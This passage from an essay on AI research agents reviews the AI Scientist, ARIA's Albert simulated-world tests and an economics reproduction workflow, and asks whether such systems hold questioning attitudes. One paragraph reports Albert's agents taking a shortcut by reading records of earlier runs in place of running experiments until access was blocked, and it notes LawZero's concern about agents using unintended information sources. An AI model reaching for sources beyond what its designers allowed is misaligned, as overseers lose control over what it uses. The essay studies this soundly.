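Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes one of the systems that go from a topic to a finished paper. Its developers presented the system in *Nature* in March 2026. Given a broad research area in machine learning, the AI Scientist reads earlier work, proposes questions, writes and runs code to test its ideas, and drafts a paper. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that AI had written some of the submissions but not which ones. One paper received an average score of 6.33, which was high enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The developers withdrew all three, as they had agreed beforehand.

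The system can run without help, but for these papers people chose the topic and selected the most promising work at each major stage. The system proposed the questions, but these selections influenced which ones were pursued. The reviewers decided whether a paper was good enough for the workshop, not whether its conclusion was true.

A test by the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had a clearer standard of truth. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) built a system called Albert and gave it five simulated worlds to investigate. Each world had about five hidden rules that differed from those of real science, so Albert could not rely on remembered facts. Albert divides the work among several agents. After an Explorer makes initial observations, a Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director chooses which hypothesis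 to test, and a Technician runs the experiment. They repeat this until the Director judges the theory complete or 24 hours have passed.

Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and kept its best result. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world, and with Gemini 3.5 Flash it found every rule of a world about causes and effects. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. The rules Albert found are real discoveries within the simulations, and some took well-chosen experiments to find.

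However, the scoring ignores false claims. A model that finds three rules and makes up two more gets the same score as one that finds three and reports the rest as unknown, so the test gives no credit for suspending judgment. It also cannot show whether the Director stopped for good reason, because submitting too much doesn't lower the score.

When Albert's agents could see records of earlier runs, some took a shortcut and read them instead of doing their own experiments, until ARIA blocked access. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old records are evidence too. LawZero worries that an agent with a question to answer may use any source of information within reach, including ones its designers never meant it to use, and the agents' use of old records is a harmless example.

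In a second test, Albert had to find a good recipe for a material with 40 adjustable ingredients, using noisy measurements that each lowered the score after the first 15. Letting models write their own code did not reliably help. When they could write code, Gemini 3.1 ran about 159 experiments on average and GPT-5.4 about 35. Gemini found better materials but lost many more points for its experiments. Scores like these depend on a norm of inquiry about when to stop, and ARIA had to set the number of points deducted per experiment before anyone could say which model had stopped at the right time.

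Systems can also extend people's existing research. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, applied a language model to the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them, and in 496 it made a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy. For 923 articles, it developed a new extension of the analysis that suited the article's goals and assumptions. The model worked out these extensions within topics that the original economists had already decided were worth studying.

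| Study | Who set the question | Who decided when to stop | What counted as settling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilcox and colleagues | The researchers, using published findings | The model, by answering or abstaining | The published finding |
| Huang and colleagues | The researchers | The model | Whether the facts it had collected fixed the answer |
| Baig and colleagues | The researchers | Nobody, since each test was a single choice | The experts' preferences |
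| Hong | Epoch's staff | The model, by handing in its work | Grades from Epoch's staff |
| Vector Institute | People chose the topic, and the system proposed questions | The system, with people selecting work along the way | The workshop reviewers' scores |
| Rowstron and Chadha | ARIA | The Director, or the time limit | AI graders who knew the hidden rules, with some human checks |
| Schwartz and colleagues | The original economists, with extensions from the model | The model | For reproductions, a match with the published findings |

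People set the main question in every one of these studies, but the system usually decided when to stop, so that decision is the best place to look for something like a settled or open question in a machine. The models in Huang and colleagues' tests did badly at this because they stopped before they had the facts they needed.

### Ability and attitude

A system that chooses questions poorly may still have questioning attitudes. A curious child may ask questions that could never settle the matter, and many keen scientists spend years on bad ideas. Models might fail these tests because they lack interest in the answer, but they might also lack knowledge, have bad habits from training or stop too early. Choosing good questions also does not require a questioning attitude, since the search program did it better than the models.

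Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that two systems can produce the same outputs by different processes, so a machine that produces the kind of paper a scientist would write may not have done what the scientist did. They hold that intelligence is a process of trying, failing and revising, which includes deciding which problems are worth solving. In their view, agents built on language models carry out some parts of this process and only appear to carry out others, such as declining to answer, and none of these agents frames the problem it is solving.

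The last claim is too strong if framing a problem only means turning a broad topic into a definite question, because the AI Scientist does that. It is more plausible if framing means deciding for oneself what is worth knowing, but inquiry does not require that, as the case of the disenchanted scientist showed. Rowstron and Chadha are unsure how original such systems can be. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026), another version of their report, they mention the criticism that models cannot come up with hypotheses "against the canon", and invite suggestions for experiments that could test it.

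Ines's search for news of her train suggests a more direct test for questioning attitudes. She would have stopped searching once she got an answer from any source, but she kept going when the departures board was blank. Experimenters could give an agent the answer by an unexpected route and see whether it stops, or disable its usual tool and see whether it finds another. They could also look for an internal state that seems to represent the open question, alter that state and check whether the search changes. If such a state started, guided and ended the search, it would do what Guilielmo says questioning attitudes do.

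Even if an agent passed this test, the result would show little about LawZero's Predictor. Albert chooses actions to find the rules, and the AI Scientist works towards a paper, so their successes do not show that a system without goals could do the same. A fairer test would give a predictor Albert's records and have it estimate how probable each possible rule is and how much each available experiment would reveal. A person or a short, fixed program would then choose the experiments and decide when to stop. Comparing the results with Albert's would show how much of Albert's success depends on having an agent in charge. None of these studies made that comparison.
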